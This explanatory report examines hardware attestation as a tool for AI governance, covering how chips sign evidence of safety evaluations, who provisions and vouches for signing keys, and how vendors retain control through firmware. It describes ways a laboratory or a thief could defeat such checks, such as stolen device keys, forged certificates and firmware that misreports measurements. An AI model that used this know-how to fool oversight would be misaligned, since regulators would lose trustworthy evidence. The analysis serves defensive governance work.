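# Trust in chip vendors and key provisioning when hardware attestation is used for AI governance

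## What hardware attestation is and whom it asks us to trust

In hardware attestation, a computer chip produces a signed statement about its own identity and the software it is running, which others can check remotely. The chip signs with a secret key inside the hardware that is meant to be out of reach of the people who own and operate the machine. Attestation is ordinarily used for computer security. For example, an office network can turn away a laptop whose software has changed, and a hospital can refuse to send patient records to a machine in an unknown state. Interest in using it for AI governance dates back to at least 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) described attestation as one of several hardware mechanisms that could help AI developers support their claims with evidence.

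Regulators and other outsiders have few ways to check what a developer says about its models. Attestation might let them check some statements without receiving a copy of the model. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the companies that designed the chip, manufactured it, put a key in it and vouch for that key.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also uses "attestation" in a second, unrelated sense, for documents in which a company records that it has approved or reviewed an AI model. These documents rely on a person's word and need no special chip.

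### The case of a safety evaluation

Suppose a regulator requires a laboratory to run a safety evaluation, E, on a model it has trained, M, before releasing it. The laboratory runs E in a data centre it controls and reports a result, R. The regulator wants to know whether the laboratory really ran E on M and got R. Here the regulator is the inspecting party and the laboratory is the inspected party. In other cases, the inspecting party could be an auditor or a foreign state, and the inspected party could be a cloud company or a state.

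A dishonest laboratory could cheat on an evaluation by running a better-behaved model than the one it means to release, softening the questions, or reporting a false score. The regulator could prevent this by running the evaluation itself, but the laboratory will not want to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are usually the laboratory's most valuable secret. The regulator may also want to keep the test questions secret, since a laboratory that knows them can train a model to pass.

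Signed logs from the laboratory's own software are limited evidence of what happened. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, observes that such a log can be well formed and still describe something that never happened, because the software that wrote it is the software in question: "the witness is also the suspect". Attestation is meant to provide evidence from a layer beneath that software.

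### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. A hash can therefore stand in for a model that is too large or too secret to hand over.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The holder of the private key computes a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that private key from exactly that message. The signature does not show whether the message is true.

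A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain person, company or device. The key that signed the certificate may have a certificate of its own, and so on up a chain, until the checker reaches a root key, which no higher key certifies and which the checker decided beforehand to accept.

### One attestation, step by step

The exchange begins when the verifier, a service that checks attestation evidence, challenges the laboratory's machine by sending it an unpredictable random number called a nonce. The machine must include the nonce in what it signs, so the laboratory cannot replay an old attestation that may no longer describe the machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the 2023 description of attestation by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical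 standards. The document also allows signed timestamps, but notes that many protected environments have no clock of their own to rely on. A nonce shows that the chip signed after the challenge, but the signed information may be much older, because a machine can store what it recorded at start-up and sign it later.

Next, the machine takes measurements, which are hashes of code or configuration that it records so that later changes can be detected. Permanent code in the chip hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the machine. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can do the same for an application. Each layer checks the one above it, but nothing checks the lowest layer, called the root of trust, so the verifier has to accept it on other grounds. To answer the regulator's question, the machine must also hash the model,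 the evaluation's code and questions, and the result. Sokolov warns that measuring the model takes engineering work that not all operators have done.

Then the chip signs. Written compactly, it produces

σ = Sign(k, n ‖ b ‖ H(M) ‖ H(E) ‖ H(R))

where k is the private signing key, n the nonce, b the measurements of the system software, H the hash function, and ‖ means that the items stand one after another in a single message. The authority of k goes back to the device key, a secret unique to that chip. Because all the hashes sit under one signature, the laboratory cannot keep a genuine attestation and slip a better result into it.

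The verifier checks σ with the matching public key. This check alone proves little, since anyone can make a key pair on a laptop. So the verifier also follows the certificate chain from that public key up to the root key of the vendor, the company that designed and sold the chip. The chain includes the vendor's endorsement, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip with certain properties.

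The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes it expects to see. The vendor would normally supply those for the chip's own firmware. The regulator, or whoever wrote the evaluation, would supply the one for E, and the hash of M might come from the laboratory's earlier registration. A measurement need not match one exact value, since a policy might accept any of several firmware versions.

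Finally, the regulator decides whether to accept the result. Even if the verifier reports that everything matches, the regulator may refuse the result because, for example, the chip is not one that the laboratory declared.

Sokolov tried most of this sequence on a small scale. His set-up accepted a valid, fresh attestation, flagged one in which he had altered the model's measurement, rejected an old attestation checked against a new nonce, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature. He acknowledges that he simulated the chip in software, used a stand-in digest instead of a real model file, and did not have his verifier check endorsements. The experiment is decent evidence that the logic works, but it doesn't test whether the vendor can be trusted, because no vendor took part.

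### The roles and who fills them

Birkholz and colleagues give names to the parties in such an exchange. The table lists the five that matter most here alongside their counterparts in the safety-evaluation case.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | In the safety-evaluation case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The laboratory's machine |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against endorsements, reference values and a policy | A service that the regulator, an independent body or the vendor runs |
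| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The regulator |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's keys and abilities | The chip vendor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The vendor for firmware; the regulator or the test's author for E; the earlier registration for M |

The architecture allows one organisation to fill any combination of these roles. For example, a vendor could endorse the chip, supply the reference values for its firmware and run the verifier. A regulator that consulted such a verifier would be relying on one company for all three.

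The word "verifier" has two meanings here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states might check each other's AI development, calls the inspected party the "Prover" and the inspecting party the "Verifier". The IETF's verifier is only the service that checks the evidence, and it may belong to someone other than the inspecting party.

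### How near this is to practice

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that comes close to the safety-evaluation case. It runs benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that is supposed to keep code and data out of reach of the machine's own operator. After the developer and the auditor have each checked an attestation showing that the environment started from approved software, the developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted. The environment runs the test, releases one aggregate result, and signs a statement binding that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. A user of the model can later obtain evidence that the model answering has the same hash as the audited one.

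The team ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The prototype worked but was slow, producing 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 per second at $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics processors with built-in support could reduce the overhead to about five times. They also state that every participant must trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype is Amazon. Amazon also ran the data centre, so the trial did not include the harder situation, in which the model's developer controls the machine.

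Baker and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute has used similar features in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, which builds open-source privacy software. They add that there are reasons to expect the present implementations to be hackable.

Attestation also has proposed uses beyond safety evaluations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would sign a count of their computation, so that a developer could show whether a training run had crossed a reporting threshold such as the 10²⁶ operations in US Executive Order 14110. Chips could also help establish their location by answering timed challenges from servers at known places, since a prompt reply limits how far away the chip can be. This would be useful to a government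 that restricts chip exports, but it fails if an owner can copy a chip's key to another machine. A more forceful proposal is an operating licence, under which a chip would slow down or stop unless it held a signed permit for a limited amount of computation. Intel already sells access to some chip functions through a comparable scheme. Licences add another party to trust, because whoever holds the key that signs them is in effect the governing authority (*Resourced Authority*, 2026).

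### From the operator's word to the vendor's

Without attestation, the regulator must rely on what the laboratory reports, perhaps supported by logs. With attestation, the regulator depends much less on the laboratory and much more on the vendor, the factory that made the chip (often run by another company), the verifier, and the provisioning chain, meaning all the people, factories, machines and certificates through which a chip gets its device key and endorsement. Sokolov writes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to software for judging grant applications, likewise treats the strength of the evidence as depending partly on trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure.

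Shifting trust from the laboratory to the chip vendor is probably worthwhile in many cases. Sokolov compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators believe because the crew neither built it nor controls who opens it. A chip vendor has no obvious stake in whether one customer passed one safety evaluation, and a false endorsement would need help from people outside the laboratory. Still, the laboratory may be an important customer, and O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain that relies heavily on Nvidia to design AI chips and on TSMC to make them. A failure at a vendor that supplies most of the laboratories could cast doubt on all their reports at once, whereas a lie by one laboratory spoils only one report.

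Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice somebody makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. If a certificate chain ends at a root key on the verifier's list, somebody has chosen to trust the vendor, but that is no evidence that the vendor's factories are secure. A verifier can narrow this choice by accepting only the keys of individual chips it has listed. The regulator might do this for the machines the laboratory has declared, although somebody would first have to establish that those keys are in genuine chips.

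### When the owner is the adversary

Vendors developed much of this technology for companies that rent machines from a cloud provider, rather than for AI governance. These companies do not want the provider's staff, or an intruder in the provider's systems, to read their data or change their programs. Baker and colleagues describe this as the more common use of such features. Brundage and colleagues add that a customer might want assurance that a cloud AI service is not running a weaker model than the one it advertises. In these arrangements the provider usually wants the protection to work, because it is part of what the provider sells, and an attack on its own customers could ruin the business.

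In the safety-evaluation case, that shared interest may be missing. O'Gara and colleagues note that earlier work on chip security largely aimed to protect users, whereas in governance "the users themselves could be attackers". An owner can take its time, open the machine, practise on spare chips and decide who enters the building. Birkholz and colleagues give physical possession as a reason for a verifier to trust machines on its own premises and distrust machines that others own, but the regulator has to rely on a machine that someone else owns.

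How hard an owner would try to defeat attestation depends on what it has to lose. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and are very averse to discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. A company under a domestic regulator would probably not defy it openly, because it has a business to protect. A state-backed laboratory might have help from intelligence services, and possibly influence over a chip factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states, since a backdoor introduced during design, packaging or manufacture can spread through an entire production run. It therefore sets a modest standard for protection against states, which is that the hardware should be tamper-evident. Interference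 should leave traces that an inspection can find, even if a state could overcome the hardware's tamper-resistance, meaning the features that make interference difficult or costly.

A threat model is the list of attackers and attacks that a security claim covers. A vendor's assurance to cloud customers can be true within its threat model and still not cover the attacker the regulator worries about most.

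### What a valid attestation takes for granted

An attestation is valid when the signature verifies, the certificate chain ends at an accepted root, and the measurements match the reference values. Even if the cryptography is beyond doubt, seven further conditions must hold for the regulator to conclude that the laboratory ran E on M and got R. If the regulator gave each condition a 95 per cent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all seven hold would be only about 70 per cent. They are not really independent, since as many as five may depend on the same vendor, so the figure only illustrates how quickly small doubts add up.

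1. The key is secret. Only the chip can sign with its device key; no copy has survived at the factory, and nobody has extracted one since. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the chip's protection or the process that supplies its keys can forge evidence.
2. The endorsement is honest. The vendor has vouched only for keys in genuine chips with the properties it states, and nobody has tricked or compelled it into vouching for another.
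3. The chip is as designed. Neither a designer nor the factory has added a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to the circuits that alters what the chip does.
4. The firmware is sound. The low-level software that takes and reports the measurements has no flaw that would let the laboratory falsify them. A flawed version on the approved list will still match its reference value.
5. Nobody has interfered with the hardware since it left the factory. In the safety-evaluation case the laboratory has had charge of the machine the whole time.
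6. The reference values are right, and the verifier applies them honestly. The expected hashes belong to system software that somebody competent has examined, to the evaluation that the regulator intended, and to the model that the laboratory will actually release.
7. The claim stays within the measurements. In the phrase of *Resourced Authority*, attestation "delivers facts, not semantics". Hashes of M, E and R can show that a certain test ran on a certain model with a certain result, and they leave open whether the test was any good at finding danger.

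## How a chip gets its signing key

The first two conditions on that list, a secret key and an honest endorsement, depend mainly on what happens before the laboratory receives the machine. A new chip has no identity, so somebody has to give it a secret or make it generate one, then learn the matching public key and sign a certificate for it. The chip usually stores the secret in fuses, tiny links that an electric current can permanently change, so mistakes at this stage tend to last for the life of the chip.

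An attacker can copy, replace or weaken a chip's signing key. With a copy of the secret, the attacker can sign statements that seem to come from that chip. To replace the key, the attacker gets the vendor to certify a key that the attacker made, which doesn't require knowing any real chip's secret. To weaken the key, the attacker arranges for the chip to pick its secret from a small or predictable set, so that the attacker can work it out later.

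### Who handles the key

The table shows the stages from a chip's design to its installation in a server. One company may handle several stages, and contractors often handle some of them.

| Stage | Part in provisioning | What a dishonest insider or an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design house | Designs the random number generator, the fuses and the circuits that can read them | Weaken the generator in every chip of a product, or leave a hidden way to read the secret |
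| Foundry | Makes the circuits on silicon wafers | Alter those circuits, or copy any secret that is part of the layout itself |
| Packaging and test site | Powers up the chip, writes the fuses or starts key generation, and reads out the public key | Copy a secret on its way into the chip, or send off a different public key |
| Vendor's key facility | Generates secrets and may store copies | Copy the secrets of many chips at once |
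| Certificate authority | Signs the certificates for device keys | Certify a key that has no chip behind it |
| Server maker | Mounts the chips and installs firmware | Swap a chip, or leave a test key in the firmware |

The key facility and the certificate authority normally keep their keys in hardware security modules, which are locked-down computers that use a key without releasing it. These modules make the keys harder to steal, but they don't stop an improper request that looks legitimate, because they sign whatever an authorised person submits.

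The test site is therefore important to security, even though its role is small. A technician there could send the certificate authority a public key from a laptop along with those from real chips. If the authority signs it, the laptop has a genuine certificate and can pass for a chip. The vendor can make this harder by putting a secret into each chip at an earlier stage and having the chip use it to authenticate its public key, but then the earlier stage needs the same protection. The vendor can also check that the number of certificates matches the number of chips that left the production line.

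The division of labour differs between vendors. Intel makes many of its own processors, so one company fills most of the roles in the table, whereas Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its AI chips. Involving more companies creates more places where somebody could steal a key, but also more people who might notice the theft. Those extra people would do little to reassure a state that regards all of these companies as belonging to the other side. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for verification that relies on features inside AI chips.

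### Three ways to create the secret

The vendor can generate the secret outside the chip and inject it. A hardware security module produces a random number, the vendor sends it encrypted to the test site, and equipment there writes it into the chip's fuses. The vendor can test its random number generator thoroughly and keep a record of what went into each chip. But because the secret has existed outside the chip, nobody can prove afterwards that every other copy is gone.

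The chip can instead generate the secret itself. Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside its chips, generates the key pair for what Apple calls the Silicon Identity Key, and Apple collects only the public key during manufacturing. No copy of the secret ever needs to exist outside the chip. The key's security then depends on the chip's random number generator, which has to work properly when the chip first runs and which outsiders can't easily inspect.

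Checking the public keys for duplicates is a partial test of such a generator. If n chips each get a random key from N possible keys, the expected number of matching pairs is about n²/2N. With ten million chips and a generator that can produce only 2³² different keys, there would be about 11,600 matching pairs, and anyone with a list of the public keys would notice. With 2⁶⁴ possible keys, the expected number falls to about 0.000003. Every chip's key would look unique, but a state with a great deal of computing power might be able to search the whole set. The test therefore catches carelessness but would probably miss competent sabotage.

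The third method uses a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny accidental differences between pieces of silicon. A common version uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell settles at 0 or 1 at power-up, and in a given chip most cells settle the same way every time. The resulting pattern identifies the chip much like a fingerprint, but some bits vary between power-ups. A cryptographic key must be exactly the same each time, so these variations have to be corrected.

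1. At enrolment the chip reads its pattern, w. It picks a random codeword c from an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings so different from one another that a few errors in one can be undone.
2. It stores h = w ⊕ c, where ⊕ means that a bit of the result is 1 wherever the two inputs differ.
3. At a later start-up it reads a slightly different pattern, w′, and computes h ⊕ w′. The result is c with errors in the places where w and w′ differ.
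4. It corrects the errors, recovers c exactly, and hashes c to get the key.

The chip can keep the helper data h in ordinary storage, provided the pattern w is unpredictable enough that h doesn't reveal the secret c. No secret is stored in the fuses while the power is off, which makes it harder for an owner to find one by opening the chip. But this barely changes the provisioning problem. Somebody at the test site still has to read out the public key and pass it to the certificate authority, and the foundry could still alter the circuit so that the pattern is less random than it seems.

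Keys that the chip generates itself seem better for AI governance if the concern is that the vendor could keep copies, because the vendor then has no copy that could be stolen or handed over. A designer can also hash an injected secret together with one that the chip generated. An attacker would then need to know both secrets, and a faulty generator alone would not expose the key.

### Deriving keys from the firmware

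If a chip signed directly with its first secret, one bug in a program able to read that secret would permanently compromise the chip's identity. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design from an industry standards body, the Trusted Computing Group, avoids this: the chip uses the first secret once at each start-up and then blocks access to it. Intel's *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023) lists DICE among the technologies becoming building blocks of supply-chain security.

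Call the first secret UDS, for unique device secret, and the first firmware that the chip loads F₀. Permanent circuits or code in the chip compute

CDI₀ = HMAC(UDS, H(F₀))

where H is a hash function, as before, and HMAC is a hash that takes a secret as one of its inputs. The same inputs always give the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to get back from the output to the secret. The result has the name compound device identifier. (The standard allows other one-way functions in place of HMAC.) The hardware then blocks all access to UDS until the next reset, and hands CDI₀ to F₀. Before starting the next program, F₁, the firmware computes

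CDI₁ = HMAC(CDI₀, H(F₁))

and erases CDI₀. Each program can derive a signing key pair from its own secret. The firmware can also sign a certificate for the key of the program above it and include that program's hash, so the verifier receives a short chain of certificates that describes how the machine started.

If the laboratory alters F₀ to report false measurements, H(F₀) changes and so does CDI₀. The machine then derives a different key pair, for which the vendor has issued no certificate. The altered firmware cannot compute the old key, because that would require UDS. If an attacker learns CDI₀ through a bug in F₀, the vendor can publish a corrected F₀, which produces a new CDI₀ that the attacker does not know.

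None of this protects against somebody who has a copy of UDS. They can take the published firmware, compute every later secret on a laptop and sign as the chip. Even an honest firmware update changes the keys, so the vendor has to learn the new ones and certify them. It can request them from each chip or keep enough information to compute them itself.

### Intel's keys

Intel took the second approach. Its processors offer attestation through two technologies. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a program in a sealed region of memory called an enclave, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer typically rents. Intel supports the same certificate-based attestation on all its products with TDX and on some of those with SGX.

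*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and two other Intel engineers, 2021) explains that each processor has two root keys. Programs use the sealing root key, indirectly, to encrypt data that only the same machine should be able to read later. The provisioning root key is the basis of attestation, and Intel keeps a copy of it. According to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, a third-party guide, the provisioning keys originate in a hardware security module at an offline Intel facility, and Intel stores all of them in databases. By contrast, a support agent told a customer, essencejay, on Intel's support forum that Intel generates the sealing root key at random, burns it into the processor and removes every trace of it from its own systems, though outsiders have no way to check this.

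The processor derives a provisioning certification key (PCK) from the provisioning root key and the version of its low-level software. According to Intel's documentation, only enclaves that Intel has signed can use the PCK. One of these enclaves uses it to certify an attestation key that another enclave has generated, and the attestation key signs the statement that goes to the verifier. An intermediate Intel authority signs the PCK's certificate, and Intel's root key signs the intermediate authority's certificate. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* specifies the format of these certificates and their revocation lists. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, a guide for users of a data-analysis system, says that users must trust Intel to store the authority's key securely and use it only in the documented ways.

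Intel has the provisioning root keys, so it can compute the private PCK of any of these processors, which is how it issues the certificates. Intel, or a thief with access to the database, could therefore sign a convincing statement about an enclave that never ran, and the verifier would have no cryptographic way to tell. The arrangement also lets Intel certify new keys after a security update without contacting a single machine. Johnson and colleagues point out that cloud companies can download certificates in bulk, so their servers never have to communicate with Intel while running. A cloud customer may find this trade-off fair, but a government that suspects Intel of helping a rival would find it much harder to accept.

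Servers with more than one processor complicate matters, because a program may move between processors and needs the same keys on each. The machine therefore creates shared "platform keys" when it first starts after assembly. As Intel describes the process, it goes like this:

1. The processors' internal software generates random 128-bit platform keys, and each processor encrypts its own copy with a key from its fuses.
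2. The machine produces a manifest that identifies its processors, carries a signature from each one, and contains the platform keys in a form that only the registration service can decrypt.
3. The registration service, which Intel runs, looks up the certificate for each processor in its database. It rejects the machine if a certificate is missing or revoked, if a signature fails, or if the processors do not belong together.
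4. If the machine passes, the service works out its certification keys and issues certificates for them. A machine that fails can still run enclaves but cannot attest.

The platform keys are readable to Intel's registration server but never to the server maker. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a machine can have only one registration service at a time, since a user would otherwise have to trust two.

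The factory reset is more awkward for a regulator. Intel lets owners erase a server's platform keys and generate new ones when the server changes hands or is put to a new use, and each reset gives the machine a new platform identity. A regulator with a list of declared machines might therefore see one disappear and a new one appear, even though both contain the same processors. Each processor keeps its own registration number, so Intel's service could presumably link the two identities. A regulator would want either that information or a rule against unannounced resets.

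Intel has published the structure of its system in considerable detail, but outsiders can't learn from this how many copies of the provisioning root keys exist, which employees can use them, or how Intel would detect that one had been stolen.

### AMD's and NVIDIA's keys

SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, has a shorter chain. According to AMD's public specifications, a root key for each processor generation signs an intermediate key, which signs the certificate for each chip's Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. The chip derives this endorsement key from its hardware secrets and firmware versions, and signs attestations with it directly. Anyone can download the certificate from AMD's website by supplying the chip's identifier and firmware versions. Since AMD can issue certificates for new firmware without any input from the chip, it presumably holds either the chip's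 secret or something that serves the same purpose. The specifications give little detail on how the secret gets into the chip or who safeguards what AMD holds.

AMD offers cloud companies an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. AMD derives it from a secret that belongs to the cloud company rather than to a chip, and the company loads the key into its machines. An attestation signed with this key shows that it came from a genuine AMD processor at that company, but not which one. This helps a cloud company that doesn't want customers to count its servers, but a regulator who needs to know which machine ran a safety evaluation could not learn that from the attestation.

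NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors have offered attestation since the H100 generation. NVIDIA says that each H100 receives a unique private key in its fuses during manufacture, and that NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. The H100 returns a certificate chain that starts at an NVIDIA root, passes through certificates for the chip family and for provisioning, and ends with those for the individual chip and its first firmware. This chain resembles the DICE arrangement. An outsider cannot tell from NVIDIA's public material at which site the key enters the chip, whose staff operate the equipment, or whether any copy of the key survives.

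An AI server normally needs two of these chains, because the software that prepares the model runs on an Intel or AMD processor while the model runs on an NVIDIA one. To cover the whole machine, a verifier has to accept both vendors' endorsements. Requiring both does not in itself add protection, because a false statement from either part may be enough to mislead the regulator unless the two parts are designed to check each other.

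### What a thief could do with each key

A thief with one device key can impersonate only one chip, but can sign any number of statements from any number of machines. A laboratory with the key could run an evaluation on undeclared hardware, or not run it at all, and sign with the identity of a declared chip. Because all those statements would carry the same identity, a verifier that kept records might notice that one chip was apparently doing more work than it could, and could then reject its key.

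A thief who steals an intermediate key can certify chips in a whole product family, including chips that don't exist. Each invented chip could have a plausible identity and report a modest workload, so the records would look normal. Comparing the certified identities with the vendor's sales records might expose the invented chips. A stolen root key would let a thief do the same for everything beneath that root. No higher key exists to revoke a root key, so verifiers would have to learn of the theft another way. AMD has a separate root for each processor generation, which would limit the damage to one generation.

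Recovering from the theft of an authority's key is expensive but possible. The secrets inside the genuine chips are still safe, so the vendor can set up a new authority, certify the same public keys again from its records, and tell verifiers to reject the old certificates. The theft of a database of device secrets is worse, because the thief can sign as any chip in the database and nobody can write new secrets into the fuses. For an Intel server with several processors, new platform keys would probably not help either, because the registration service identifies the processors by keys that also come from their fuses. The certificate hierarchy doesn't show the risk of keeping such a database, since its theft leaves every certificate correct and every authority's key safe.

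### Four failures

In 2011 the security company RSA lost secrets of this kind. Its SecurID tokens, small devices that displayed a new login code every minute or so, each contained a secret number, and RSA kept copies. In March the company disclosed that intruders had stolen information about SecurID from its network. In June, after attackers used that information against the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, RSA offered to replace customers' tokens, of which about 40 million were in use. Its parent company set aside $66 million for the response. The tokens worked as designed, but RSA failed to protect its own copies of its customers' secrets. This is the closest of the four cases to Intel's position. One difference is that a server needs a copy of a token's secret number to check its codes, whereas an attestation verifier needs only a public key, so keeping a second copy of the secret is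 convenient for attestation but not necessary.

Generating keys on the chip would have prevented the RSA theft, but it did not protect users of Infineon's security chips. In October 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University, disclosed that software in these chips had for years generated RSA keys whose private half an attacker could compute from the public half. For a common key length, this would cost tens of thousands of dollars at most. The flaw affected login devices, the security chips in many personal computers, and identity cards, including about 750,000 Estonian ones. Infineon and the computer makers issued firmware updates, after which owners had to generate new keys. Estonia suspended the affected cards' certificates in November and moved the cards to another type of key. On-chip generation is secure only if the chip produces unpredictable keys. Infineon's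 products had passed independent security certification, so it seems the examiners had assumed that they did.

Estonia had a second problem with its cards. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (2020), Arnis Parsovs analysed the certificates in the country's public directory and found that the manufacturer, Gemalto, had in some cases generated private keys outside the chip, against the security requirements. In several cases it had put the same private key into different people's cards, which allowed them to impersonate each other. The problem affected on the order of ten thousand cards. The authorities revoked certificates in 2018 and took Gemalto to court. Estonia was a technically capable customer with a contract that specified what the manufacturer had to do, but it still relied on the manufacturer to follow it. A card with an injected key behaves exactly like one that generated its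 own, so the evidence came to light only because the certificates were public and somebody compared them.

The PKfail case, which the security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024, involved carelessness further down the chain. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to computer makers, included a test key in its sample code, labelled as not to be trusted. The key controls which software a computer will accept at start-up, and each computer maker was supposed to replace it, but many did not. Binarly found the test keys in several hundred models from well-known makers, in firmware from 2012 to 2024, and the private half of one had leaked. To fix the problem, each maker had to issue new firmware with a proper key, and each owner had to install it. An attacker with the leaked key could start a machine with altered software that the firmware accepted as approved. PKfail therefore undermines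 the measurements that attestation reports, although it did not expose any attestation keys.

None of these failures required a spy in a chip factory. Outsiders found three of them by examining public keys or firmware that anyone could obtain, and RSA discovered its own intruders. The list is bound to be biased towards errors that leave traces, so it would probably not include a case in which a foundry secretly weakened a key generator for an intelligence agency.

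### Key ceremonies and Apple's servers

Vendors usually protect their most valuable keys with a key ceremony. Several people meet, each with only part of what is needed to unlock a hardware security module. They follow a written script, and witnesses record what they do. A ceremony protects well against one corrupt employee but less well against a company that has decided to cheat, because the company chooses the participants.

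Apple has published the fullest account of such controls for AI hardware. Its *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) introduces the servers that handle requests too demanding for a phone. At the factory, workers record and take high-resolution images of each server's components, then seal the case and activate a tamper switch. At the data centre, several Apple teams examine the server again and compare data from independent sources while an observer unaffiliated with Apple watches. Apple then issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret in that server's Secure Enclave. A customer's phone will not send data to a server that lacks a valid certificate.

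Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an outside audit, describes in more detail how Apple issues the certificates. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part in the signing ceremony, which may cover thousands of servers at once. They first confirm that the software running the ceremony is an approved version. The software compares each server's measurements with approved values in a public log, and a server must pass five checks before the offline security modules sign its certificate. The participants also confirm that those modules have issued no certificates outside a ceremony, a direct defence against someone replacing a key. The auditors concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026.

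This is much better evidence than a vendor's bare assurance, but it covers less than a regulator might assume. The checks are meant to confirm that a server has not changed between leaving the factory and arriving, so they would pass a chip that somebody had altered earlier. The auditors did not examine physical security at the three companies that host some of the servers, and they say that controls of this kind may miss design flaws in components. Ernst & Young wrote the report for Apple's management, certain enterprise customers and members of a research programme, and its terms forbid anyone else to rely on it. A regulator would therefore have to negotiate access or commission its own audit.

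Apple has since extended Private Cloud Compute to chips it does not make. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which Apple published in 2026, describes running the service in Google's data centres with NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors that have TDX, and a Google security chip. Apple keeps a ledger of every machine in that fleet, and it can add entries but not remove them unnoticed. For parts that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple says it is phasing in these protections over a preview period, so it is too early to judge how well they work. They do suggest that a large customer can get more from chip vendors than the standard product offers.

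Similar treatment for the chips in AI laboratories would be laborious but possible. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, and they describe large training runs as using more than 100,000 of them. If one ceremony can handle a few thousand servers with eight graphics processors each, a handful of ceremonies would cover a cluster of that size. Custody is a harder problem, because Apple keeps control of its own servers from the factory to the data centre, whereas a laboratory under inspection takes charge of its machines on delivery. The machines would have to be imaged and given certificates before delivery, with someone the regulator trusts present.

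## What the vendor still controls after the chip is sold

A laboratory controls its machines once they are delivered, but it still needs the vendor to keep their attestations acceptable. The vendor signs the chip's firmware, publishes reference values for it, decides which versions are safe enough, revokes keys, and runs the online services that verifiers consult. A regulator that relies on these attestations must therefore keep trusting the vendor for as long as the chip is in use.

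Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) say in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical guide to AMD's protection for virtual machines, that users must also trust AMD's key service to hand out authentic certificates. They write that a user exchanges trust in many parties "for concentrated trust in one". The firmware and the key service can both change after the sale, so one inspection at the factory would not show that they remain trustworthy.

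### Signing firmware

Most modern server chips use secure boot, in which permanent code in the chip checks firmware against the vendor's key and starts only firmware the vendor has signed. Many chips also have rollback protection, which stores a version number and will not run anything older, so an owner cannot reinstall a version with a known flaw.

The vendor's control over firmware could be useful for governance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a firmware update that would limit chips to approved functions, for example by preventing training across more than 16 graphics processors, with rollback protection to keep the limit in place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that such an update would probably need substantial help from the chip's designer, because accelerator designs are generally proprietary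 and secure boot requires signed firmware. But the designer could later remove the limit by signing a newer version, since rollback protection only blocks older ones.

The same authority lets a vendor change what an attestation means. In the safety-evaluation case, the chip signs a message that includes b, the measurements of the system software. The signature shows that some firmware, F, put b into the message. To conclude that the machine is running the software with that hash, the regulator must also assume that F computes hashes correctly. The vendor could sign different firmware, F′, that reports b whatever the machine is running. The signature would verify and b would match its reference value, but the attestation would no longer be evidence of which software is running.

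Whether the regulator could notice a firmware change depends on how the chip identifies its firmware. As Asad and colleagues describe it, an AMD attestation report gives the firmware's version numbers, which also help determine the chip's signing key. If the key depends on nothing else about the firmware, AMD could sign two different programs with the same version numbers, and their reports would look alike. Under DICE, the second program would have a different key because its hash differs. A regulator that kept records would see the new key, but every honest update would also produce one.

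The vendor usually can't install firmware F′ itself, since the operator decides what to load. Deliberate misuse therefore usually requires the vendor and the operator to cooperate, or an operator with a stolen signing key. An accidental flaw in the firmware requires no such cooperation. If the vendor goes out of business or stops supporting a product, the chips continue to run but nobody can fix them.

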